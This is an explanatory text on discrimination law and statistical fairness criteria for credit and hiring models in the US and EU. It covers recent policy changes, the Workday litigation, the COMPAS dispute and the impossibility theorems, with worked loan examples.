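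An alternative found using old records may also do worse on new applicants. For this reason, Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas argue in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* that no purely numerical definition will work and that the law needs a standard of reasonable search. The two sides can disagree about what counts as "equally effective" even when both have the data. The online lender Upstart and Relman Colfax, a civil-rights law firm that monitored its model, ended their work in 2024 without agreeing on how much accuracy an alternative could lose.

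A team cannot search without comparing groups, which critics say risks disparate treatment. In the leading case, *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), New Haven threw out a firefighter promotion exam because white candidates had done better and the city feared a disparate-impact claim. The Supreme Court held that the city had discriminated against those who passed, since it had no strong basis for expecting to lose such a claim. Kim (2022) argues in *Race-Aware Algorithms* that considering race while designing a model is not always discrimination, because removing an unjustified disadvantage differs from granting a preference. Unlike New Haven, a lender choosing between two untested models has also not yet promised anyone anything. Its legal position would be much weaker if it set a lower threshold for group B, and Title VII expressly forbids employers to use different cut-off scores by race or sex.

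### Objective justification in the EU

Under the EU directives, a neutral rule is indirectly discriminatory if it puts people with a protected characteristic at a particular disadvantage, unless it is objectively justified. The lender needs a legitimate aim, such as avoiding bad loans, and its means must be appropriate and necessary. The model is appropriate if it helps identify who will repay. It is necessary, roughly, if no less harmful method would achieve the aim equally well, so searching for alternatives is part of the justification.

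The burden of proof therefore differs between the US and the EU. A US complainant has to find a less discriminatory alternative to the lender's model. In the EU, once a claimant has established facts that suggest discrimination, the lender must prove that its model was necessary, which will be difficult if it never looked for an alternative.

EU law has no counterpart to the four-fifths rule. In *Seymour-Smith* (1999), the European Court of Justice considered a British rule that protected workers from unfair dismissal only after two years in a job. In 1985, 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women met the condition, a ratio of 0.89. The Court thought that this gap did not appear considerable, but added that a smaller gap could be evidence of discrimination if it persisted over a long period. *CHEZ* (2015) concerned an electricity company that had hung its meters six metres up in a mainly Roma district.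 The Court held that a "particular disadvantage" need not be especially serious.

*Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2021) concludes from such cases that European judges decide case by case which groups to compare, what evidence to accept and how large a disparity to allow. Where statistics are missing, they often rely on intuition and common sense. A developer who fixes one threshold in code makes those decisions in place of the court, and may make them wrongly. The paper admits that this flexibility leaves developers without clear guidance, and that automated discrimination can be too subtle for judges to detect by intuition.

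Their answer is to standardise the evidence and leave the verdict to the judge. The measure they propose is conditional demographic disparity. It compares a group's share of the refusals with its share of the approvals. Group B receives 600 of the 1,000 refusals and 400 of the 1,000 approvals, so it has 60% of the bad outcomes and 40% of the good ones, a disparity of 20 percentage points. The "conditional" part repeats the comparison among people who are alike in some relevant respect. For example, the same approvals could divide by income like this:

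| | Higher income | Lower income |
|---|---|---|
| Group A, approved out of all applicants | 525 of 700 | 75 of 300 |
| Group B, approved out of all applicants | 225 of 300 | 175 of 700 |
| Approval rate in each group | 75% | 25% |
| Group B's share of refusals | 30% | 70% |
| Group B's share of approvals | 30% | 70% |

Within each income band the disparity is zero. The whole 20-point gap arises because more of group B's applicants have low incomes. A lender would present this table as its defence. A claimant would reply that the lender has no need to rely so heavily on income, or that group B's incomes are low because of discrimination elsewhere. The calculation cannot settle that argument, and Wachter and colleagues do not intend it to. Conditioning on enough variables can make almost any disparity disappear, so the choice of variables needs as much justification as the model does.

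### The American dispute of 2025 and 2026

The US government has stopped enforcing much of its disparate-impact law. Executive Order 14281, which President Trump signed on 23 April 2025, made it US policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible", according to DCI Consulting's *More States Uphold Disparate Impact Theory Despite Federal Opposition*. The EEOC then told its staff to close pending disparate-impact cases by 30 September 2025. JD Supra's *EEOC to Close All Pending Disparate Impact Investigations by September 30, 2025* reports that the people who had brought the cases would get letters allowing them to sue within 90 days.

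On 9 June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel went further and declared the EEOC's Guidelines unconstitutional. It argued that nearly every hiring practice affects some group more than another, so an employer who fears liability for statistical disparities alone will start making decisions by race. Its main example is *Ricci*. To avoid that result, the Office would treat disparate impact only as a way to detect likely intentional discrimination, and it proposed three limits.

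Under the first limit, an employer need only show that a practice is a rational or helpful way to serve a valid business purpose. Aptitude tests and background checks would count as job-related unless someone proved otherwise. Under the second, the complainant must prove that the practice itself caused the disparity, rather than outside factors or other practices. Under the third, the complainant must prove that an alternative would work just as well and cost no more, and loses if either point is reasonably debatable.

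If a court applied these limits to the loan example, the lender would easily pass the first, since almost any credit model is a rational way to predict repayment. On the second, it would attribute the disparity to group B's lower incomes. It could still lose on the third, because the alternative model in the earlier table would not reduce its profit, though an alternative that was even slightly less profitable would not be enough to defeat it. Multiplicity therefore matters even under the narrowest reading of the law, but only for a complainant who can get the data needed to find the alternative.

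The opinion is hard to reconcile with *Griggs*, where the Supreme Court said that a lack of discriminatory intent does not make a harmful practice lawful. The Office of Legal Counsel replies that the facts of that case suggested intent anyway, because the company had segregated its jobs and introduced a new test on the day Title VII took effect. That account may be accurate, but the Court did not base its decision on it. The National Women's Law Center's *OLC EEOC Opinion Explainer* (2026) describes the three limits as changes to the standards that courts now apply. *Ricci* also supports both sides, because it shows that existing law already punishes an employer who overreacts to unequal results.

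The opinion lacks the force of law, so courts do not have to follow it, but Crowell & Moring expects defendants to use the opinion's arguments (*DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability*, 2026). Former leaders of the enforcement agencies warned employers about relying on it. Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* reports their view that disparate-impact law is one of the few legal checks on automated hiring tools, and that the opinion would let employers use such tools without validating them.

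The EEOC also plans to withdraw the Guidelines, including the four-fifths rule. Its agenda projected a final rule in November 2026, effective in January 2027, and Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported in October that the proposal had gone to the White House for review. Employers have long validated tests by following the Guidelines, for instance by showing that scores correlate with important parts of the work. According to National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026), after withdrawal the statute would still require employers to prove business necessity, but they would no longer have an accepted method of doing so.

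The EEOC also wants to withdraw the separate rules on keeping records, but DirectEmployers (2026) reported that the government had renewed the existing requirement in June, through June 2029. An employer that deleted its data on applicants' race and sex now could break a current rule and lose the evidence for its defence.

Many states are moving the other way. In September 2026 the 14 attorneys general said that neither the President nor federal agencies can rewrite laws passed by Congress, and that their states would keep enforcing both federal and state protections. They listed getting a loan among the opportunities these laws protect. DCI Consulting reports that some states have written disparate impact into their own statutes and that some have formally adopted the Uniform Guidelines. The four-fifths rule may therefore remain in use after its withdrawal by the agency that helped write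 it.

### *Mobley v. Workday*

Private lawsuits also continue. In the most closely watched, Derek Mobley and other job applicants allege that screening tools from Workday, which supplies hiring software to employers, discriminated against them based on race, age and disability. No court has yet decided whether the tools discriminate. The rulings so far concern who can be sued and under which laws.

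Workday doesn't employ the people its software screens. According to Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026), the court accepted that Workday could still be liable as its customers' agent, because they had plausibly delegated rejecting and advancing candidates to it. The age claim has gone furthest. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reported that the court conditionally allowed it to proceed on behalf of a larger group, treating the use of Workday's recommendation system as a single policy. In July 2026 the judge refused Workday an immediate appeal on whether applicants can bring such claims. The Office of Legal Counsel's opinion would help Workday little here, since it expressly does not address age discrimination.

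On 22 June 2026 the judge also let claims under California law proceed. Workday allegedly designed and ran the tools from its California headquarters, so it could be liable under the state's law for its own conduct even where the applicants lived elsewhere (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*). The judge also allowed one applicant to argue that the software inferred her disability from proxies such as medical leave. The judge dismissed another applicant's new race claim, but only because the applicant had not asked permission to add it.

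In an earlier order, from May 2026, a magistrate judge ruled that Workday did not have to hand over its bias-testing data, because its lawyers had curated the data and attorney-client privilege protected it (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing And Applicant Data*). US companies therefore have a reason to run fairness tests through their lawyers. But a company usually cannot keep test results secret and also rely on them to show that its product is fair.

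### Lending rules and state AI laws

Lenders face similar uncertainty under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, because the Supreme Court has never decided whether it allows disparate-impact claims. The Court accepted such claims under the Fair Housing Act, which applies to mortgages, in *Inclusive Communities* (2015). Regulators long assumed that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act allows them too. In July 2025 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, stopped examining them for disparate impact. That November the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed amending its lending regulation to state that the Act does not cover disparate impact. The Federal Trade Commission, which polices many lenders that are not banks, gave up disparate-impact cases in August 2026, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*.

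State officials can still act. In July 2025 Massachusetts reached a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest Operations, a student-loan company, over its automated underwriting. The state alleged that the company had never tested its models for disparate impact, and that one of them penalised Black and Hispanic applicants by using the average default rate of the college they had attended. The model used no data on race, and a team that checked only whether its inputs included protected characteristics would have approved it.

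Colorado tried to regulate such systems directly with a 2024 AI law that required developers and users of high-risk systems, including those for lending and hiring, to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. In August 2025 the legislature postponed the law's start from February to June 2026 to allow time for further changes, so a lender should check the current statute before designing a system around the 2024 version. New York City has a narrower law that requires bias audits of automated hiring tools.

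### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act adds duties that apply before anyone complains. It classes systems that assess people's creditworthiness or screen job applicants as high-risk. Article 10(2)(f) requires providers of high-risk systems to examine the training, validation and test data for biases that could lead to discrimination prohibited by EU law. Article 10(2)(g) requires them to take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate the biases they find. A new Article 4a permits some use of sensitive personal data for this purpose, under strict conditions.

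Article 10 specifies no measure or threshold. It also concerns data, whereas discrimination law concerns what happens to people. A lender could examine its data thoroughly and still use a model that indirectly discriminates, and a court would not accept the examination as a justification.

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 moved the date to 2 December 2027 for systems such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. The delay does not affect the directives on race and sex, which already apply to credit models.

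### One lender, two markets

A lender that operates in both the United States and the EU can use much of the same work in both markets, including part of the list of protected groups. US credit law covers race, sex, marital status, age and income from public assistance. The EU's race and sex directives are narrower, but a consumer-credit directive that applies from 20 November 2026 also forbids discrimination on the grounds listed in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which include disability, age and religion. The lists overlap but are not identical, so the "Groups" line of the requirement needs a version for each market.

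The lender can use the four-fifths ratio as an alarm in both places, but given *Seymour-Smith*, it needs a second alarm for smaller gaps that persist from quarter to quarter. In the EU it should also record the disparity within income bands and its reasons for choosing those bands. If these lines were added to the specimen requirement, the equal-opportunity criterion would remain, but the team would also have to explain the gap between 60% and 40%, which the specimen now leaves unexplained.

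The search for alternative models is harder to share between the EU and the United States. An EU court may expect the lender to show that it looked for a less harmful model and adopted one if it worked as well. In the United States, the Office of Legal Counsel regards even a neutral action as intentional discrimination when its purpose is to alter the racial balance. Choosing a model because it approves more of group B could therefore help the lender in the EU but lead refused members of group A to bring a claim in the United States. The safer course there is to apply one model and one threshold to everyone, and to record the business case for the chosen model alongside its effects on each group. The lender may still end up with a different model in each market. This is less wasteful than it sounds, because the applicants and their credit files differ too.

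US and EU practice also conflict over secrecy. National Law Review suggests that US employers analyse their data under attorney-client privilege. Providers of high-risk systems in the EU will have to keep technical documentation and show it to the authorities on request. A team that runs one set of tests for both markets has to decide before it starts whether to document them for its lawyers or for a regulator.

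## Ways to measure whether groups are treated equally

The example requirement compares how often the lender approves people in each group who would repay. Researchers have proposed dozens of other comparisons, and the same model can pass some and fail others. Most of these comparisons are group criteria, which require some share or probability to be equal across groups. Individual fairness compares pairs of people instead.

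The formulas for the group criteria use four variables. G is the applicant's group, A or B. Y is the outcome, with Y = 1 if the applicant would repay. D is the decision, with D = 1 if the lender approves the application, and S is the score. For example, P(D = 1 | G = A) is the probability that the lender approves a member of group A.

Suppose the model in the loan example now gives every applicant one of four scores, and the lender approves everyone who scores at least 0.7.

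| Score | Group A applicants | Would repay | Group B applicants | Would repay | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 300 | 270 | 200 | 180 | Approve |
| 0.7 | 300 | 210 | 200 | 140 | Approve |
| 0.5 | 200 | 100 | 50 | 25 | Refuse |
| 0.1 | 200 | 20 | 550 | 55 | Refuse |
| Total | 1,000 | 600 | 1,000 | 400 | |

The totals are the same as before. The model satisfies four of the six main group criteria.

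| Criterion | What the lender compares | Group A | Group B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Share of applicants approved | 60% | 40% | Fails |
| Conditional demographic parity | Share approved at higher and at lower incomes | 75%, 25% | 75%, 25% | Passes |
| Equal opportunity | Share approved among those who would repay | 80% | 80% | Passes |
| Equalised odds | Share approved among those who would repay and among those who would default | 80%, 30% | 80%, 13.3% | Fails |
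| Predictive parity | Share of approved applicants who repay | 80% | 80% | Passes |
| Calibration within groups | Share who would repay at each score | 90%, 70%, 50%, 10% | 90%, 70%, 50%, 10% | Passes |

These figures cover only people who applied. If the lender's staff were rude enough to drive away a representative half of group B's would-be applicants, the group would get 200 loans instead of 400, but every percentage in the table would stay the same. The textbook chapter *Relative notions of fairness* uses a similar case to argue that statistical criteria alone cannot show that a system is fair.

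### Three families

Researchers sort the group criteria into three families, according to which facts must be statistically unrelated. *Separation-Utility Pareto Frontier* (2026) gives the standard definitions. In the loan example's letters, where ⊥ means "is independent of" and the vertical bar means "given", they are:

- Independence: D ⊥ G. Knowing an applicant's group does not help anyone guess the decision.
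- Separation: D ⊥ G | Y. The group does not help anyone guess the decision once they know whether the applicant would repay.
- Sufficiency: Y ⊥ G | D, or Y ⊥ G | S for a score. The group does not help anyone guess whether the applicant would repay once they know the decision or the score.

*fairmodels* (2021), which describes a software tool for detecting bias, links each family to a point of view. Its example is COMPAS, a score that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Independence reflects the view of society, which may want courts to imprison the same share of every group. Separation reflects the view of an innocent defendant, who wants the same chance of acquittal as an innocent person from any other group. Sufficiency reflects the view of a judge, who wants a conviction to be equally reliable whoever the defendant is.

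*A Moral Framework for Understanding of Fair ML through Economic Models* (2018) shows that demographic parity, equalised odds and a version of predictive parity are each a special case of equality of opportunity, the principle that people's prospects should not depend on irrelevant characteristics. So people who favour different criteria may agree on the principle but disagree about which characteristics are irrelevant.

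### Independence: equal shares of the loans

Demographic parity requires equal selection rates:

P(D = 1 | G = A) = P(D = 1 | G = B)

The moral idea behind demographic parity is that the groups have an equal claim to credit. Members of group B can complain that they get only 40% of the loans although they are half of the applicants. The obvious objection is that individuals differ in ways that matter to a lender. *Relative notions of fairness* replies that differences in ability and ambition may cancel out across large groups, in which case a gap between groups suggests that their members had unequal chances earlier in life.

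Hardt and colleagues object that demographic parity can rule out even a perfect model. If 600 people in group A and 400 in an equally large group B would repay their loans, a lender that predicted every repayment correctly would approve the two groups at different rates and so violate parity. The objection is strong if repayment is a fair basis for lending, but weaker if group B's lower repayment rate is itself the result of discrimination.

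A lender can also satisfy demographic parity while choosing carelessly among one group's applicants. Suppose it approves the 600 best-scoring applicants from group A and picks 600 from group B by lottery. The selection rates are equal, but about 360 of group B's loans default, compared with 120 of group A's. The lender then has a record that seems to justify refusing group B in future. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, call this a self-fulfilling prophecy. They mention firms whose auditors checked that enough minority candidates got interviews, while the firms took less care to invite the strongest ones. Hardt and colleagues point out that this can also happen without ill will, when a model has little training data about one group and so chooses badly among its members.

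Conditional demographic parity makes the same comparison among people who are alike in some legitimate respect E, such as income. *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) writes it as an equation that must hold for every value e of that factor:

P(D = 1 | E = e, G = A) = P(D = 1 | E = e, G = B)

An applicant from group B could complain under this criterion if people in group A with the same income got loans more often, which does not happen in the loan example.

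The result depends on the choice of E. Suppose a lender approves everyone with a university degree and refuses everyone else, although degrees do not help to predict repayment. If 600 members of group A and 200 of the 1,000 members of group B have degrees, the lender turns away 800 people from group B for no good reason. If E is whether someone has a degree, the lender still satisfies the criterion, because it approves everyone with a degree and nobody without one in both groups. Similarly, comparing only workers with diplomas in *Griggs* would have left out the people whom the diploma rule excluded.

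### Separation: equal chances for people who would repay

Equal opportunity requires equal true positive rates:

P(D = 1 | Y = 1, G = A) = P(D = 1 | Y = 1, G = B)

Equalised odds adds the same equation for Y = 0, so the false positive rates must be equal too. In the loan example, the true positive rates match, but the false positive rates are 120 out of 400 (30%) in group A and 80 out of 600 (13.3%) in group B.

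Both criteria assume that people who would repay have the same claim to a loan whatever their group, so an applicant whom the lender wrongly refuses has a complaint. A perfect model meets both criteria. Hardt and colleagues, who proposed them, also argue that they give a lender a reason to collect better information about a group for which it predicts poorly. Normally, the lender would let that group bear the burden of its mistakes. If the law or the lender's own policy requires equal error rates, more of that burden falls on the lender.

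The loan example fails equalised odds even though the lender uses one threshold for everyone. The lender approved 30% of future defaulters in group A but only 13.3% in group B. In group A, 30 future defaulters scored 0.9 and 90 scored 0.7, which was high enough for approval. In group B, 495 of the 600 future defaulters scored 0.1 and were refused. The gap comes from how the scores are spread within each group, since the lender treats people with the same score alike.

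Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, see a basic flaw in comparing groups' error rates. In their view, a lender's decisions are fair if it holds everyone to the same standard, and the only way to check this is to look at applicants near the approval threshold. Error rates also average over people far above and far below the threshold, so they can differ between groups even when the standard is the same. Economists call this the problem of infra-marginality.

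Corbett-Davies and Goel also dispute the argument about incentives, using court records from Broward County, Florida. Their model predicted new arrests for violence about equally well for Black and white defendants, scoring 0.76 and 0.75 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But at the same threshold, it wrongly marked a far larger share of Black defendants as dangerous. Better data would not necessarily close such a gap. Corbett-Davies and Goel closed it by deliberately making the data worse, giving low-risk and high-risk Black defendants the same average score. The false positive rates became equal only when accuracy for Black defendants had fallen to 0.57. A court using those scores would choose which Black defendants to detain largely by chance.

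This is a good reason not to equalise false positive rates alone. It is a weaker objection to equalised odds, because blurring the predictions also makes the model miss more people who would go on to offend, and comparing true positive rates could reveal this.

Equal opportunity does not count loans to people who will default, so a predatory lender can satisfy it. A lender that profits from late fees could approve 800 members of group B by lottery. About 320 of them would repay and 480 would default. The true positive rate for group B would be 320 out of 400, the same 80% as in group A, but four times as many people in group B as in group A would end up with debts they could not pay. The lender would fail equalised odds, because its false positive rate would be 80% for group B and 30% for group A.

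But a lender can satisfy equalised odds without changing its decision on any of the original 2,000 applicants. Suppose it advertises to 500 more people in group A who are certain to default, and refuses them all. Group A's false positive rate falls from 120 out of 400 to 120 out of 900, or 13.3%, the same as group B's. Corbett-Davies and Goel describe a similar effect in courts. If the police begin arresting more Black people for minor drug offences, and judges release them because they are low-risk, the false positive rate for Black defendants falls even though the new policy arguably harms Black people.

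### Sufficiency: approvals and scores that mean the same thing

Predictive parity requires approved applicants to repay equally often in each group:

P(Y = 1 | D = 1, G = A) = P(Y = 1 | D = 1, G = B)

Calibration within groups makes a similar comparison at every score s:

P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = A) = P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = B)

Both express the idea that the same evidence should mean the same thing whoever it describes. This matters to the lender, which needs to rely on its scores, and also to applicants. If a score of 0.5 meant a 50% chance of repayment in group A but 70% in group B, the lender would be refusing people in group B who were as reliable as those it approved in group A.

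*Separation-Utility Pareto Frontier* lists predictive parity as another name for sufficiency, while *Machine learning fairness notions* treats it as a weaker condition. In the loan example, approved applicants repay equally often in both groups, but 30% of the people refused in group A would have repaid, compared with 13.3% in group B. The lender's decisions therefore satisfy predictive parity in the weaker sense but not sufficiency, which also covers refusals. The 30% and 13.3% figures match the false positive rates by coincidence.

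Predictive parity also depends on the threshold. If the lender lowered its threshold to 0.5, the share of approved applicants who repay would be 72.5% in group A and 76.7% in group B. The true positive rates would also diverge, to 96.7% and 86.3%, so the model would fail the specimen requirement. The scores would still be calibrated, because calibration does not depend on the threshold. A team therefore has to repeat most of its fairness tests whenever the threshold changes, even if the model stays the same.

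Ordinary training often produces calibrated scores, at least when the features are detailed enough to reveal people's groups, so *Relative notions of fairness* regards calibration as little more than a sanity check. Checking it can still expose problems. In the Broward County data, fewer than half of the women with a COMPAS score of seven reoffended, compared with more than 60% of the men. Women with a score of seven were about as risky as men with a score of five, so a judge who did not adjust the scores for sex would detain some women who were less dangerous than men who went free. Corbett-Davies and Goel report that Wisconsin deals with this by using separate risk tools for women and men. A lender could not safely do the same, because using sex as an input to a credit decision is disparate treatment.

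A lender can easily satisfy predictive parity unjustly, because the criterion leaves out everyone the lender refuses. The lender could throw away every second application from group B unread. It would then approve about 200 people from the group instead of 400, and about 160 of them would repay, which is still 80%.

Worse, a lender can use calibrated scores and still refuse everyone in a group. Suppose it ignores what it knows about individual members of group B and gives them all a score of 0.4. The score is calibrated because 40% of the group would repay, but it is below the threshold, so the lender refuses all 1,000 members, including the 400 who would have repaid. Corbett-Davies and Goel compare this to redlining, using the example of a bank that bases its scores only on postcodes and ignores income and credit history. If Black and white residents of each postcode default equally often,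 the scores are calibrated, but the bank can still refuse nearly all Black applicants by refusing the riskier postcodes. A lender could also do this by accident if it never collected the information that distinguishes reliable borrowers in group B from unreliable ones.

### Individual fairness

In several of these cases, the lender treats two very similar people differently, and the group totals don't show it. Dwork and colleagues proposed requiring that any two people who are similar with respect to the task get similar decisions. *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) connects this idea to Aristotle's view of justice as consistency.

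To make it precise, someone must first choose a distance d(x, y) between any two people x and y. It is 0 if they are alike for the purposes of the decision and 1 if they are completely different. The decision may involve chance, so p(x) is the probability that the lender approves x. The lender is individually fair if, for every pair of applicants,

|p(x) − p(y)| ≤ d(x, y)

Mathematicians call this a Lipschitz condition. It limits how quickly the result can change as one moves from one person to another.

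For example, suppose the distance between two applicants is the difference between their estimated chances of repaying, and two people have estimates of 0.71 and 0.69. With a threshold of 0.7, the lender will certainly approve the first and refuse the second. Their approval probabilities differ by 1 but their distance is only 0.02, so the lender violates the condition. Any strict threshold violates it when two people's scores are close enough together on opposite sides of the threshold.

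The lender could satisfy the condition by approving each person with a probability equal to their estimate, which would be 71%, 69% and 40%. But it would then lend to one in ten of the people who scored 0.1, which few lenders could afford. A looser version of the condition multiplies the distance by a constant. If the constant is 5, the chance of approval can rise steadily from 0% at a score of 0.6 to 100% at 0.8. The three applicants then have chances of 55%, 45% and 0%, and the two similar applicants differ by ten percentage points, the most the condition allows. Many people dislike deciding loans by lottery, but a lender can get a similar effect by offering a loan to everyone in the middle range and raising the interest rate gradually as the score falls.

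Individual fairness doesn't guarantee that groups get equal results. Dwork and colleagues prove that, under the strict condition, the largest possible gap between two groups' selection rates equals the "earthmover distance" between the groups. This is the smallest average distance that members of one group would have to move for its distribution to match the other's. If distance is measured as the difference in score, the earthmover distance between groups A and B is 0.2, so an individually fair lender could have a gap of up to 20 percentage points. A lender that approves each person with a probability equal to their score reaches that limit, with selection rates of 60% and 40%. A critic who objected to the original gap would object to this rule for the same reason.

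### Who decides which people are similar

The usual objection to individual fairness is that it leaves the whole moral question to the choice of distance measure. *Providing a Philosophical Critique and Guidance of Fairness Metrics* (2021) describes the definition as appealing but says it raises the obvious question of what it means to be similar. Comparing people's recorded attributes doesn't settle this question. *Towards Fair Predictions* (2026) gives the example of a young, obese person and an old, fit one, whose recorded attributes are very different but who may have a similar risk of stroke.

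One loan applicant may have repaid bank loans for ten years, while another has paid rent and informal loans on time for just as long. If the distance measure counts only bank loans, the two might be 0.6 apart, which would allow the lender to approve the first with 90% probability and the second with 30%. If it counts every kind of payment, they might be 0.05 apart, and their approval probabilities could differ by at most five percentage points. The lender would be individually fair by whichever measure it used. If group B borrows more through informal channels, the choice of measure largely determines how the lender treats the group.

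Dwork and colleagues admit that justifying the distance measure is one of the hardest parts of their approach, but argue that lenders already use such measures implicitly when they treat people with the same credit score as alike. They want the measure to be public so that people can criticise and improve it, and suggest that a regulator could impose one or a civil-rights organisation could propose one. Choosing a measure would still require a moral judgment, but the lender would no longer be the one making it.

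Another reply is to have people judge how similar applicants are. Dwork and colleagues consider asking an expert panel to judge the distance between some pairs of applicants and inferring the rest. *Providing a Philosophical Critique and Guidance of Fairness Metrics* discusses a later proposal by Christina Ilvento that relies on a human arbiter. People can recognise similarities that the records miss, such as the stroke patients', but the measure will also reproduce any prejudice the judges share.

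The objection also applies, less visibly, to the group criteria. Equal opportunity treats everyone who would repay as alike, and conditional demographic parity treats everyone with the same income as alike. Corbett-Davies and Goel prefer to treat people with similar risk similarly, using the most accurate estimates available, which makes risk the measure of similarity. But individual fairness gives a team more to justify, because it needs a defensible distance for every pair of applicants, while equal opportunity needs only one defensible target variable. Hardt and colleagues cite the difficulty of finding a suitable distance as a reason to work with recorded outcomes instead.

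Even with a reasonable distance measure, a lender can follow the rule and still shut out a group. Dwork and colleagues imagine a population in which 10% of people belong to a protected group, and 90% of that group have low credit scores. Only 10% of everyone else have low scores. A hostile lender could show everyone with a low score an insulting advertisement to drive them away. It would treat similar people identically, yet it could lose 90% of the protected group as customers and only 10% of everyone else.

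One proposal for such cases is to require demographic parity between the groups while still treating similar people similarly within each group. The lender would also try to minimize differences in how it treats similar people from different groups, but could not always avoid them. Two equally reliable applicants might then have different chances of a loan because of their group, which in the United States would invite a claim of disparate treatment.

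## Why the fairness criteria conflict

A lender that tries to satisfy every group fairness criterion at once will usually fail. This conflict between criteria became widely known through a dispute about COMPAS, a tool that rates a defendant's risk of reoffending from 1 to 10. In May 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, used the same court records to argue that it was not. Both organisations calculated correctly, but they compared different fractions.

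### The COMPAS dispute

ProPublica obtained the COMPAS scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, from 2013 and 2014, and looked up who was arrested again within two years. Its *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* counts a score of 5 or more as a prediction that the defendant would reoffend.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Higher risk, new arrest (true positives) | 1,369 | 505 |
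| Higher risk, no new arrest (false positives) | 805 | 349 |
| Lower risk, new arrest (false negatives) | 532 | 461 |
| Lower risk, no new arrest (true negatives) | 990 | 1,139 |
| False positive rate | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| False negative rate | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Share of higher-risk defendants with a new arrest | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica based its case on the two error rates. Among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have a higher-risk label. Among those who did reoffend, white defendants were much more likely than Black defendants to have a lower-risk label.

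Northpointe relied on the last line of the table, which shows predictive parity: a higher-risk label was about equally reliable for both groups. Northpointe later became part of equivant, whose *Response to ProPublica* "unequivocally rejects" the finding of racial bias. ProPublica answered that Northpointe was describing how well the tool served its customers, mainly judges, and that things look very different to defendants whom the tool wrongly labels as future criminals.

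Some critics thought ProPublica's cut-off was too low, but Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, found that the gap in error rates persisted at a stricter cut-off of 7. ProPublica's data also mistakenly included too many reoffenders, 45.1% of the total instead of 36.2%, according to *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019). Correcting this lowers the share of people with a higher-risk label who reoffended, which changes the figures Northpointe relied on. It has little effect on the false positive and false negative rates, so ProPublica's main finding still holds.

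### How unequal base rates force the conflict

Chouldechova used one equation to show why COMPAS could not have satisfied both sides. In the equation, p is a group's base rate, TPR and FPR are its true and false positive rates, and PPV (positive predictive value) is the share of positive predictions that are correct.

In a group of N people, pN have the outcome being predicted, and the model correctly identifies TPR × pN of them. Another (1 − p)N people don't have the outcome, and the model wrongly flags FPR × (1 − p)N of them. Dividing the wrong flags by the correct ones must give (1 − PPV)/PPV, because PPV is the share of flags that are correct. Rearranging gives

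FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

In the loan example, a positive prediction means approval, and the lender's PPV and TPR are both 80% in each group. The equation gives:

- Group A: 0.6/0.4 × 0.2/0.8 × 0.8 = 0.30
- Group B: 0.4/0.6 × 0.2/0.8 × 0.8 = 0.133

These are the lender's actual false positive rates. The last two terms are the same for both groups, so the whole gap comes from the first term, which is 2.25 times as large for group A. If the lender keeps equal opportunity and predictive parity, it cannot equalise the false positive rates by retraining its model.

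The equation also works for COMPAS. The first term is 1.06 for Black defendants and 0.65 for white defendants, because their base rates of new arrests were 51% and 39%. That difference alone would make the false positive rate 1.63 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants. The actual ratio was 1.91, so unequal base rates explain much of the gap. The rest arises because COMPAS at this cut-off flagged 72% of Black reoffenders and only 52% of white ones, though its slightly more reliable labels for Black defendants partly offset this effect.

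Psychologists and statisticians had found similar conflicts in the 1960s and 1970s, when they tried to define fairness for educational and employment tests. Few people working on machine learning seem to have known about this work.

### The theorem for scores

Chouldechova's equation concerns yes-or-no predictions. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores. They considered three conditions: the score must be calibrated within each group, people who have the outcome must get the same average score in both groups, and so must people who do not have it. The last two correspond to equal error rates in yes-or-no predictions. A score can meet all three only if the groups have equal base rates or it predicts every outcome perfectly.

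The proof is short enough to work through for the lender. When a score is calibrated, 0.7 means that 70% of the people with that score would repay. Adding up everyone's scores therefore gives the number of people who would repay, which is 600 in group A and 400 in group B. Let y be the average score of someone who would repay and x the average score of someone who would default. If both averages are the same in the two groups, then

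400x + 600y = 600 (group A)

600x + 400y = 400 (group B)

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives y − x = 1. Scores only run from 0 to 1, so everyone who would default must score 0 and everyone who would repay must score 1. If the base rates were equal, the two equations would be identical, and the lender could satisfy both by giving everyone the same score, but that score wouldn't help the lender choose between applicants.

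The lender's current scores are calibrated, so they must fail at least one of the other two conditions, and they fail both. People who would repay score 0.74 on average in group A and 0.70 in group B, while people who would default average 0.40 in group A and 0.20 in group B.

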